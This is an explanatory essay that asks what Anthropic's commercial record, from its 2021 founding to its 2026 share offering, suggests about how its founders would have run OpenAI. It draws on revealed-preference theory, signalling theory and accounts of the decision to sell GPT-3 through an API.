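# What Anthropic's commercial record shows about how its founders would have run OpenAI

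## The founders, the two companies and the question

Anthropic is an American company that trains and sells large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Its models are called Claude. Eight people who had worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT, started Anthropic in January 2021. Several of them had built GPT-3, the model behind OpenAI's first commercial product. According to many accounts of their departure, OpenAI was commercializing too fast for them. Less than six years later, Anthropic completed the largest share offering in history. The question is what, if anything, one can infer from Anthropic's business about how its founders would have run OpenAI's.

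### Who left

Dario Amodei was the most senior of the founders. He joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its vice president of research. When OpenAI (2020) announced his departure on 29 December 2020, it credited him with work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and with setting the research direction jointly with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. His sister Daniela Amodei worked in management. *Anthropic* (Guo, Ao and colleagues, 2026), a profile written for investors, gives her last post at OpenAI as vice president of safety and policy. Six of the eight founders co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The titles in the right-hand column, except for Ben Mann's, come from Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), published on the first day of trading.

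| Founder | Work at OpenAI | Position at Anthropic in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research; led the GPT-3 project | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Recruiting and engineering management; co-led the early language-model project; vice president of safety and policy | President |
| Tom Brown | First-named author of the GPT-3 paper | Chief compute officer |
| Jared Kaplan | Research on how models improve with size, alongside a physics post at Johns Hopkins University; GPT-3 co-author | Chief science officer |
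| Sam McCandlish | Research on how models improve with size; GPT-3 co-author | Chief architect |
| Jack Clark | Policy director; GPT-3 co-author | Head of public benefit |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | Interpretability research lead |
| Ben Mann | GPT-3 co-author | Co-leads Anthropic Labs, which develops experimental products |

There is some dispute over whether Mann belongs on the list. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reported that the company's share prospectus names seven co-founders and mentions Mann only in a footnote, as someone "often referred to as a co-founder". A spokesperson still thought it fair to call him one. He worked on GPT-3, left OpenAI with the group and has been at Anthropic from the start, so "the founders" below means all eight.

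They left OpenAI in stages. According to a forum thread from the time, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, Clark and Olah announced their exits on Twitter soon after Amodei's, Brown, McCandlish and Mann reportedly followed, and other colleagues left in January and February 2021. Accounts differ on the size of the whole group. Guo and colleagues count 14 people besides Dario Amodei who eventually moved to Anthropic. In a 2026 reconstruction republished by To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* describe a group of the two Amodeis and nearly a dozen others.

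### Two companies and their dates

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that meant to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, compared that aim with OpenAI's recent decisions. Earlier in 2019 OpenAI had created a "capped-profit" arm, which could pay investors limited returns. On 22 July OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its exclusive cloud provider. Both decisions came more than a year before Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

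Developers need such sums because nearly all the cost of creating a language model comes in training, when thousands of specialized chips process the text, before the model has a single user. The GPT-3 paper puts the training at several thousand petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for GPT-2. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations every second for a day. Running the finished model was cheap by comparison, with a hundred pages of output using a few cents' worth of electricity. A 2025 Big Technology profile of Amodei put the cost of the GPT-3 project at tens of millions of dollars and its share of OpenAI's computing power at 50 to 60 percent.

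Amodei and his colleagues expected the cost of training models to keep rising. In a 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said they had first measured the benefits of scale on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and had forecast that the same trends would hold at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. Few donors give on that scale. A laboratory that wants to stay at the front therefore needs investors, a rich partner, a government or paying customers, and the founders were among the first people with good reason to know this. This makes it hard to believe that they objected to commerce itself, unless they had another source of money in mind.

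OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and began to sell access to the model on 11 June through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends text over the internet to OpenAI's computers, which run the model and send back a continuation, so the customer never holds the model itself. In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for research, most organizations could not run so large a model on their own machines, and OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not recall a published model. On 22 September OpenAI (2020) announced that it had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

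The departures followed in December, and Anthropic started work in January 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to anyone with a web browser. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 through an API with restricted access, and a Claude chatbot for the general public that July. In June 2026 Anthropic sent a confidential draft prospectus to the US securities regulator. It filed the public version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November under the ticker ANT. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and passed the record SpaceX set in June.

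### The puzzle and three answers to it

OpenAI wrote in its December 2020 announcement that the departing group's new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". This was a former employer's summary of what the group had told it, not a commitment from the group. Still, an $81.3 billion share sale is far from what OpenAI described. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and an early investor in Anthropic, told Big Technology that Amodei had promised to run a very small company and ended up with a very large one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found a similar tension in the prospectus, where he thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company".

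One answer, the same-path view, is that the founders would have done at OpenAI roughly what OpenAI did. OpenAI has come close to saying this. When Amodei criticized his old employer in 2025, a spokesperson told Big Technology that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, model releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". The spokesperson was defending OpenAI against its sharpest rival, and the remark concerns what Anthropic did once it was competing in a market that OpenAI had largely created. It doesn't show what Anthropic's founders would have chosen in 2020.

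On the slower-path view, they would have released or scaled products later, or more gradually. Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its first model for about six months gives this view some support. Big Technology reports a more hostile version, in which some people in the industry regard him as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI down and keep control of it. Amodei angrily rejects the label. His father died of an illness that became largely curable within a few years, and he says he knows the harm delay can do. But his objection is about AI progress in general, so he could still favor fast research and a slower commercial rollout.

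On the different-manner view, the founders would have sold the same technology at a similar pace but under different rules and governance. This is nearest to how Amodei usually tells it. He described the first four years of competition between the companies to the CFR audience as "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of doing things, and he gave four examples of Anthropic's way:

- research on the insides of models, years before it had any commercial value
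- a written set of principles for training them
- the delayed release
- a policy that ties stricter safeguards to more capable models

Only the delay is about speed. Amodei is promoting his company when he talks like this, and safety-minded customers and recruits would most like to hear that it operates differently.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, according to Hagey and Jin, Amodei wrote a memo that separated "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with AI's wider dangers and opportunities. His ideal was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. That rules out a company with no business at all, but it does not settle much else, because the *Journal*'s account leaves unclear whether the percentages refer to money, staff or attention. A quarter of the effort could mean fewer and later products,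 which would fit the slower-path view, or a full-speed business attached to a much larger research programme.

### Six decisions

Part of the trouble is the word "commercialization", which lumps together choices that have little to do with one another. A company's commercial path, as the term is meant here, consists of six decisions:

- Whether to sell a model at all. OpenAI could have kept GPT-3 for its own research or given it away.
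- When to release it. For GPT-3 the gap between paper and product was a matter of weeks.
- To whom. OpenAI opened the API as a private test, with companies such as Reddit and Quizlet and a few academic researchers, and later licensed the model to Microsoft. ChatGPT went to everybody.
- On what terms. OpenAI reviewed each application before it could go live, and banned uses such as spam and harassment.
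- With whose money. OpenAI took Microsoft's, and gave Microsoft exclusive rights to host its work.
- How fast to grow. This covers hiring, new products and the amount of capital a company raises.

A company can be cautious on one of these and eager on another. OpenAI launched its API quickly but was rather strict about customers and terms. In Anthropic's early fundraising, Amodei was eager for money but wary of the influence that usually comes with it. The company accepted a reported $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange who was later disgraced, but Amodei says he saw enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried shares without votes and keep him off the board. Anthropic's approach to hiring changed over time. It tried to stay below 150 employees until the Claude chatbot came out in July 2023, but by May 2026 it had around 3,000, according to Palazzolo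 (2026) in *Anthropic*.

The three views are not strict alternatives when each decision is considered separately. The slower-path view is mostly about when to release and how fast to grow, while the different-manner view is mostly about customers, terms and money, so both could be true of the same people. The founders might have launched the API in June 2020, exactly as OpenAI did, and then held back a public chatbot in 2022. The same-path view is the hardest to support because it requires a rough match on all six decisions, and a company can closely resemble OpenAI in revenue and fundraising but differ on the terms of sale.

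### Wanting and bringing about

"How would they have run OpenAI?" can also mean either what the founders would have wanted OpenAI to do or what OpenAI would have done if they had stayed. Answering the second question requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if a past event had gone differently, and the answer depends on many people besides the founders.

At OpenAI the founders had a great deal of say over research but much less over the business. Amodei directed more than half the company's computing power during the GPT-3 project, but according to Big Technology he did not control when models were released, how they were deployed, personnel, or how OpenAI presented itself publicly. He told the magazine that many of those "are not things that you control just by training the models". Clark recalls that the group spent half its time trying to convince other people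 of its views. At Anthropic the same people are in charge. According to the prospectus, seven of them have 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a jointly owned company, although a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's conduct is therefore some evidence of what the founders want when they can decide, but much weaker evidence of what they could have persuaded Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the rest of its leadership to accept.

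How the founders would have run OpenAI may differ from how OpenAI would have acted if they had stayed. Suppose they would have preferred to hold ChatGPT back for a year. If they had stayed in their old jobs, without authority over releases, it might still have come out on the same day. Their staying could also have changed OpenAI's pace even if they had no objection to it, because Anthropic would not have existed and OpenAI would have faced one fewer competitor.

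"Had they stayed" is vague. According to Hagey and Jin, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to remain, and Amodei answered that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president. OpenAI could have kept the founders in their old jobs, agreed to Amodei's conditions, or made him chief executive, and it would have been a different company in each case. Anthropic's record is most informative about the last case.

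## What a choice can show about a preference

Suppose OpenAI had made Amodei its chief executive in 2020. Anthropic's record is a guide to how he would have run the business only if we can infer what he wanted from what he did at Anthropic, and assume he would have wanted the same at OpenAI. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the 1930s. They call a preference inferred from someone's choice among the available options a revealed preference.

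### Samuelson's idea

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in a 1938 article. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left the consumer better off. Economists of the time explained purchases by "utility", which most of them thought nobody could measure. Samuelson wanted to do without utility and start from purchases, which anyone can observe.

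To test whether someone's choices are consistent, he proposed what is now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a person who chooses x from a set of options that includes y never chooses y alone from any set that includes x. A guest who takes an apple from a bowl of apples and pears, and the next day takes only a pear from the same bowl, breaks the axiom.

Suppose a person who chooses one option over another never chooses the second when the first is available. In the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman explains that an economist can then construct a ranking that covers every pair of options and never runs in a circle, and that the person acts as if always choosing the highest-ranked option available. But the proof needs a choice from every pair and every trio of options. Anthropic's founders made each of their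 large decisions once, from one set of options, so their history fills in only a small part of any such ranking.

As Beck explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), economists routinely find a preference ranking that fits the choices they have seen and use it to predict choices from sets of options they have not seen. Anyone who uses Anthropic's business record to predict how its founders would have run OpenAI is doing the same thing without the mathematics. The prediction can be right only if the founders' ranking would have been the same at both companies.

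### Options and beliefs

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without considering the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Erna is at dinner at an acquaintance's house and politely leaves the last apple in the basket. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Adding the orange reverses her choice between an apple and no fruit, which violates the weak axiom, but her choices make sense to anyone who knows she is being polite.

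The leaders of an AI company could likewise be willing to sell a powerful chatbot once someone else had done so, but unwilling to go first. An observer with only a list of products and release dates would think they had contradicted themselves.

Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, although she is alive and he could still elope with her. If choice defined preference, Romeo would prefer death to eloping with Juliet. Similarly, when a company's leaders choose to grow fast because they think it would otherwise fail, we can learn little from that choice about how they would act if they felt safe, even if they are wrong about the danger. So whether Anthropic could have survived at a slower pace matters less than whether its founders thought it could.

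Some economists defend the definition by saying that a preference is what someone would choose if they had the option. Hausman replies that nobody can observe a hypothetical choice. We can no more observe what King Charles would choose if he could decide whether the United States stays in NATO than we can observe what he prefers. How Anthropic's founders would have run OpenAI is also hypothetical. They never ran it, so better records could not show how they did, and any answer has to rest on the same evidence as claims about what they wanted.

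In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman said that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference because it is unclear. He does not object to using behaviour as evidence, and in the later chapter he writes that "choices can be evidence of preferences, but they cannot define them."

Several philosophers have defended the theory since. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the objection that a preference cannot explain someone's choices if it merely summarizes them. Johanna Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, responds to the argument from belief. She accepts that economists need to know something about a person's beliefs, but only to describe the options correctly. In one of her examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An economist who records that Sam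 "chose to eat wasabi" will predict Sam's next meal badly. Recording that Sam "chose to eat what seemed to be avocado" allows a much better prediction, and it still treats the preference as a pattern in behaviour.

Thoma requires such descriptions to fit what the person believes about the available actions and their consequences, and to include any feature that would change the person's choice if they believed it was present or absent. Beck objects to the second requirement. The obvious reason a feature would change someone's choice is that they care about it, so an economist who follows the rule is already using information about preferences without calling it that.

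Beck seems right about this, but the dispute hardly matters here. Both sides agree that an observer has to know what options the founders believed they had. They disagree about what a preference is, and a reader who wants to know how OpenAI's business would have gone can leave that question open.

Another of Thoma's examples, which Beck develops, is closer to Anthropic's case. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary days because she likes the taste, and tea before important meetings because it keeps her calm. An observer who sees her only on ordinary days concludes that she always prefers coffee. That conclusion fits every choice the observer has seen, but it will be wrong the next time she has an important meeting. Anthropic's sales record is limited in the same way, because the company has sold its models only in a market where OpenAI was already selling.

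### Two menus

For example, a company with a strong new model and no close rival can release the model now, or wait and keep its lead. A challenger in a crowded market has a harder choice between releasing now and dropping out. Releasing now is the only option available to both.

Imagine three people who would run either company according to a fixed ranking of these options.

| Ranking, from best to worst | As leader | As challenger |
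|---|---|---|
| Wait and keep the lead, release now, drop out | Waits | Releases |
| Release now, wait and keep the lead, drop out | Releases | Releases |
| Wait and keep the lead, drop out, release now | Waits | Drops out |

The person in the top row waits when leading and releases when challenging. This breaks no axiom. The weak axiom rules out certain reversals between two options when both are available both times, and here no pair of options appears on both menus. The person in the middle row releases every time. Anyone who sees only the challenger's decision cannot tell them apart, although they would have run the leading company in opposite ways.

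The challenger's decision does rule out the ranking in the bottom row. Someone who starts a company and sells its models would rather sell than leave the field, at least given what they believed at the time. Anthropic's existence as a business therefore shows that its founders did not object to selling AI under all circumstances. It does not follow that they would have sold GPT-3 in June 2020, or opened a chatbot to the public as soon as they could.

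To choose between the top two rows, we would need to see a decision made when both releasing and waiting safely were options. A challenger might have had a third option, such as growing slowly while staying close to the front. If Anthropic's founders knew they had this option and still chose to grow as fast as they could, their choice would be strong evidence for the same-path view. Much of the disagreement is about whether they ever had such options.

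The example also assumes that "release now" means the same thing on both menus. Marek Hudík points out in *When x Becomes x′* that theorists have no systematic way to tell whether an option stays the same when the menu changes, and have relied on intuition. There is good reason to doubt the assumption here. The first company to sell a new kind of model may start a race that the fifth only joins, and somebody who worries about races could reasonably count these as different acts.

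But if every difference in circumstances makes a new option, no one ever faces the same choice twice, and no record could count against the founders' account of themselves. Hausman discusses a remedy from the philosopher John Broome, who would treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. For someone who cares about races between AI developers, a rival's earlier release of a similar model would pass this test, but a change in the company's name from OpenAI to Anthropic would not. A defender of the founders who appeals to changed circumstances should therefore say what changed and why it would matter to someone with the values the founders profess.

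### Words and costly acts

Where people never faced a choice, one can ask them what they would have preferred. A preference reported in words is called a stated preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes treating such reports either as one more piece of behaviour or as testimony from a person with special access to their own mind. The difference matters for company founders, who have reasons to say their firm puts safety first whatever their actual motives.

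Unlike choices, stated preferences can cover options the person never had. One example is Amodei's memo on "market" and "public-good" companies. He wrote it before Anthropic had products to promote, so it is more useful than a 2025 interview on the same subject.

Economists have a separate theory for acts meant to convince other people, which goes back to Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). His *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981) explains that employers cannot see how able an applicant is when they hire, or even soon afterwards, so they rely on imperfect indicators such as education. In the standard model, education can indicate ability even if students learn nothing useful, provided that a degree is easier for able people to get. Only able applicants then find a degree worth getting. An act that works this way is called a costly signal.

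The same reasoning applies to motives. In an invented example, holding back a product costs a company $300 million in sales but earns it a reputation for caution worth $200 million in customers and recruits. Leaders who care only about money will release the product, because holding back would lose them $100 million. Leaders who would give up a further $150 million for safety will hold back, because to them the delay is worth $350 million. Outsiders can therefore tell the two kinds of leaders apart. If the lost sales were only $100 million, both would hold back, and outsiders couldn't tell from the delay whether the caution was sincere or just good marketing.

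The relevant cost is the one the leaders expected when they decided. Giving up a product that later proves to be worth billions is a costly signal only if they had some idea of its value beforehand.

Fast growth is weak evidence of the founders' motives, because people who want to be rich would choose it and so would people who think safety research needs billions of dollars of computing power. A decision that loses money is better evidence, unless the company recovers most of the money through its reputation. So a few decisions against Anthropic's commercial interest could be more informative than years of rising sales.

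### When the chooser is a company

So far the chooser has been one person, but Anthropic is a company, and companies do not have states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that institutions can still behave in ways that an observer can describe as choosing by a ranking. The philosopher Francesco Guala takes preferences in economics to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes. On his account, it is at least natural to say that a company has preferences. But a company's preferences need not be those of its leaders.

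A choice made by vote may not show what the group prefers. Suppose three executives have to decide between a full release, a limited release and no release. The first ranks them in that order. The second likes a limited release best and a full release least. The third likes no release best and a limited release least, thinking that a limited release brings risk without much revenue. Two of the three prefer a full release to a limited one, two prefer a limited release to none, and two prefer none to a full release. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each executive's ranking is consistent. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third option wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

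When several people share a decision, the outcome depends on the procedure as well as on what they want, whether or not they vote. A fast launch at Anthropic might reflect the wishes of all eight founders, a compromise among them, or pressure from investors and large customers. A decision is easier to attribute to the founders when a named founder made it, explained it at the time and could have stopped it.

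The people at a company also change. Most of Anthropic's employees joined when it was already selling Claude, so a preference that shows in the company's conduct in 2026 may have come from them rather than from the founders.

### The argument from Anthropic to OpenAI

With these distinctions one can set out in full the argument that Anthropic's growth shows what its founders would have done. It needs four premises:

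1. The founders controlled Anthropic.
2. They chose fast commercial growth.
3. Their choice reflects a stable preference for such growth.
4. The same preference would have operated at OpenAI.

If all four are true, the founders would also have wanted to sell OpenAI's models quickly. This conclusion doesn't help decide between the same-path view and the different-manner view, because the founders sell quickly in both.

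The founders' voting rights support the claim about control fairly well. But the prospectus describes those rights as they stood in late 2026, and voting rights do not protect the founders from pressure by investors who can refuse to put in more money.

Anthropic's founders could decide to launch products, raise capital and hire sales staff, but they could not control how many customers would come. Fast commercial growth was therefore only partly their choice. A company whose product is far more popular than anyone forecast will grow fast even under cautious leaders, unless they turn buyers away. What the founders tried to do, and what they gave up to do it, is better evidence of what they preferred than how fast the company grew.

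The most problematic premise is that the founders' preference was stable. Hausman lists stability among economists' usual assumptions about preferences, and adds that changing one's mind is not irrational. The founders might have disliked rapid selling in 2020 but come to favour it by 2023. Their record at Anthropic would look the same as if they had always favoured it.

The word "preference" is also ambiguous. In ordinary speech, someone can prefer to go out with friends but stay home because they promised to babysit. Economists would say this person preferred to stay home, because they count every motive, apart from beliefs and constraints, as part of the preference. In the economists' sense, the founders clearly preferred growth to the alternatives they thought they had. They may have welcomed growth, or accepted it only because they thought they needed it to stay in a field they considered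 dangerous. They would be likely to grow just as fast without rivals only if they welcomed growth.

The last premise requires the founders' reasons for growing Anthropic to have applied at OpenAI too. The same aim can lead to different choices when beliefs about the consequences differ. Suppose the founders most wanted a careful company to stay at the front of AI research. At Anthropic, this could mean selling fast to pay for the next model. At OpenAI in 2020, GPT-3 was well ahead of other language models and Microsoft had promised $1 billion, so the same wish might have led them to sell slowly. But they might still have sold fast because of what they expected the next models to cost.

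The argument depends on all four premises being true. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. Each premise can therefore look quite solid even when at least one of them is probably false. The 41 percent is not the probability of the conclusion, because the founders might still have run OpenAI fast for some other reason.

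### Putting numbers on the evidence

Evidence can favour a view without proving it, and a likelihood ratio measures how strongly. It is the probability of seeing some fact if one view is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if a rival view is true. A ratio above 1 means the fact favours the first view, and a ratio below 1 means it favours the rival. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds of the first view against the rival by the ratio. This follows from the rules of probability, which the standard theory of rational choice requires a person's degrees of belief to obey. The theory does not supply the numbers to start from.

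This example uses illustrative figures and considers only the same-path and slower-path views, starting at even odds. The assumed probability that Anthropic grows fast is 0.9 if the same-path view is true and 0.6 if the slower-path view is true. The second figure is fairly high because people who would have slowed OpenAI down might still race as challengers. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 in favor of the same-path view. Anthropic's growth, among the fastest in the industry, therefore raises the probability of that view only from 50 to 60 percent.

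Anthropic also held back an early version of Claude in 2022. If the probability of such a decision is 0.2 on the same-path view and 0.5 on the slower-path view, the ratio is 0.4. Multiplying the previous odds of 1.5 to 1 by 0.4 gives 0.6 to 1, so the probability of the same-path view falls to 37.5 percent. In this example, the decision outweighs years of growth because it is much less likely on the same-path view than on the slower-path view.

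The result depends heavily on the 0.6, which people could dispute even if they agreed on every fact about Anthropic's revenue. If almost any challenger would have grown fast, whatever its founders would have done at OpenAI, the figure should be nearer 0.85, and growth alone would raise the probability of the same-path view from 50 percent to just over 51 percent. If people who favoured a slower path would usually have kept Anthropic small, the figure might be 0.3, and growth alone would raise that probability from 50 to 75 percent.

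Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two facts are independent given each view, meaning that if the view is true, learning that Anthropic withheld a product doesn't change the probability of fast growth. This may well be false, because a cautious company that held back and then watched a rival take the market might hurry to catch up. Suppose the chance of fast growth after a withheld product is 0.8 instead of 0.6 on the slower-path view, and still 0.9 on the same-path view. The combined ratio is then 0.45, and the probability of the same-path view is about 31 percent.

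## What the founders did and said about selling GPT-3

Before they started Anthropic, its founders took part in OpenAI's commercial decisions about GPT-3. OpenAI had no close rival in large language models in 2020, so it could have waited. In principle, what the founders wanted then is better evidence of how they would have run OpenAI than anything they have done since as its competitor. But few documents from the time are public. Most accounts come from people who spoke later to journalists or academics, often anonymously, and many of them had taken a side in the quarrel.

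### Build fast, release later

OpenAI had warned that people could misuse GPT-2, and a larger model would make the danger worse. According to the journalist Karen Hao in *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei argued to his colleagues after GPT-2 that OpenAI should still scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, and Altman agreed.

The argument depends on lead time, which is how long rivals need to catch up. A laboratory that is a year ahead can spend months studying a model and making it safer before anyone else releases one, but a lead of a few weeks is too short for that. Amodei wanted the biggest jump he could get. Hao reports that he wanted to use all ten thousand Nvidia chips in a supercomputer Microsoft was about to deliver at once, when most researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, which they thought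 more scientific and more predictable. Amodei insisted, with support from Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and his project took more than half of OpenAI's computing power.

Amodei pushed harder than many of his colleagues for faster research, using a machine that came out of a corporate investment. He was cautious about what should happen once the model existed.

Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, says that before training began, Amodei's safety team feared GPT-3 might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The fear reportedly held up Microsoft's $1 billion investment for months. The profile also says that Amodei wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies, and that he made much of his team's code and many of its chat channels private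 while OpenAI still encouraged staff to share their research.

What Amodei meant by holding back a release is less clear. In 2019 AI researchers usually released a model by putting its files online, where anyone could copy them, so the release couldn't be undone. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, one size at a time. The API gave customers remote access, which is much easier to withdraw, so Amodei could have opposed a release in the usual sense and still supported the API. In *Gods and Demons*, a later chapter of her book, Hao sums up his view as "accelerating AI development while throttling AI adoption". That seems broader, since adoption would include use by paying customers. However, the phrase is Hao's own, from a passage about the two camps that formed in Silicon Valley after he had left OpenAI, and she is critical of both.

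If Hao's summary is also true of 2020, Amodei wanted OpenAI to wait while it had the lead, as the slower-path view predicts. But Hao doesn't say how long the delay would have been, and holding GPT-3 back for three months would have produced a very different company from holding it back for three years.

### A deliberately dull paper

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021. "Cameron", a pseudonym for one of the OpenAI staff he interviewed, told him that GPT-3 existed "for a long time" before the paper came out, and that OpenAI delayed the paper because of worries about AGI. Cameron played this down, saying a delay of months "doesn't really count". The wait was still nervous, because another laboratory could have published first and taken the credit. The delay is a costly signal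 in the sense of the previous section, though it put scientific reputation at stake rather than sales.

The authors also tried to make the paper boring. Cameron said the aim was "just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and interdisciplinary analysis. It discusses the model's weaknesses at length and gives little prominence to samples of GPT-3's writing, the quickest way to show a casual reader what the model could do. OpenAI had introduced GPT-2 with a blog post, but it published none for GPT-3, and the authors announced the paper on Twitter. Six of Anthropic's eight founders were among the 31 authors, with Tom Brown named first, so the restraint was partly theirs, whoever suggested it.

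People who worry about AGI commonly fear that AI will become more capable faster than researchers learn to make it safe. A sensational paper could make this worse by drawing more laboratories into building large models. Amodei had disliked this kind of publicity since at least 2016. That year, according to Hagey and Jin in To Vima, he told Brockman that broadcasting the most bullish views of AI to the public might be unwise, and that the government should hear first. This preference did change, as he later became one of the loudest public voices on the dangers of AI.

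The founders' efforts to avoid a race were also patchy. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei co-wrote with others in January 2020, showed that language models improve predictably with size, and so gave rivals a reason to build bigger ones. Connor Leahy, a researcher who shares the worry about AGI but has also helped build open versions of GPT-3, thinks the harm lay in proving that scale works, which he told Shevlane was "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". In his view, it hardly matters how OpenAI sold the model, because the people who built it and published the method had already done the damage.

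Worldwide Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July 2020, nearly two months after the paper was published. Shevlane also collected about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July that mentioned the model. They rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours, and the most popular came from early API users who showed GPT-3 writing working computer code. He points out that the researchers who built GPT-3 wanted to avoid too much attention, but that a good product needs people to know about it.

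This is the clearest conflict on record between what GPT-3's researchers wanted and what selling it required. Almost any public launch would have caused it, however strict the terms. The founders could have avoided it only by waiting or by selling to a few customers who agreed to keep quiet.

### From research tool to product

According to Cameron, the API began in about early January 2020 as a service for OpenAI's own staff. Researchers had earlier put GPT-2 on Slack as a chatbot. They had noticed that the more colleagues used the large models, the more they all learned about them, and an API would let everyone in the building try GPT-3. "Pretty quickly after that," Cameron recalled, people realized it might be good enough to sell. OpenAI had its agreement with Microsoft and "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and a working product would help the relationship.

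OpenAI's June launch post supports part of this story. In it, OpenAI wrote that many of its own teams were using the API so that they could concentrate on machine learning instead of the engineering needed to run large models. It also openly described the API as a source of revenue to help cover its costs. The claim that research came before sales and the wish to please Microsoft both rest on Cameron's word. Cameron spoke anonymously and no later than 2021, which makes the account more credible than a recollection from 2025.

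If Cameron is right, nobody built GPT-3 in order to sell it. The decision to sell came late, and only about five months passed between the internal tool and the first outside users. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the private test would be free for two months. By late September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications.

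Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder signed the launch post, and none of Anthropic's founders did. Shevlane writes that GPT-3 the research project and GPT-3 the product involved different parts of the organization. That division may be the only reason the founders didn't sign, so their absence is weak evidence of a protest.

Shevlane is mainly interested in the API as a way to control misuse, and he divides the strategy into two parts. In the first, the laboratory keeps the model private and others can't easily copy it, so users have to come to the laboratory. This had failed with GPT-2, which other researchers reproduced within four to seven months. GPT-3 needed far more chips and much harder engineering. In February 2022, when Shevlane was writing and about two years after GPT-3 was trained, the largest open imitation by Leahy's group had 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers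 that make up a model), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

In the second half of the strategy, the laboratory decides what users may do. OpenAI could scan the text going into and out of the model. For each application, its reviewers asked how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They were most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. Another of Shevlane's interviewees at OpenAI, "Robin", saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2".

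A business would also do all of this, since a company that wants people to pay for a model has to stop them from getting it free. Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI may have adopted the API mainly as a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus.

Someone with Amodei's views in 2019 had good reason to support the API if he mainly feared misuse, and to oppose it if he mainly feared a race between laboratories. The API worked well against misuse because OpenAI could shut out a spammer the same day. But it did nothing to slow a race and may have sped it up, since every impressive demonstration showed competitors what they were missing. Hao's book traces a surge of interest in large language models at Google, Facebook and Chinese companies to the API's launch.

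The paper's dullness suggests that fear of a race was common among GPT-3's researchers, but there is no public record of how each founder weighed the two dangers, and they may well have differed. Shevlane notes that Jack Clark pushed for governments to pay academics to train large models. If the academics had then published those models, OpenAI would have lost the exclusive hold its strategy depended on.

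### Was selling the problem?

The most direct evidence that Amodei objected to selling comes from Kevin Roose's September 2026 article about the split in The Atlantic. In *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese report on the article, 龙玥 (Long Yue) writes that Amodei disliked OpenAI's decision to commercialize and thought it betrayed the organization's founding promise to work without needing a financial return.

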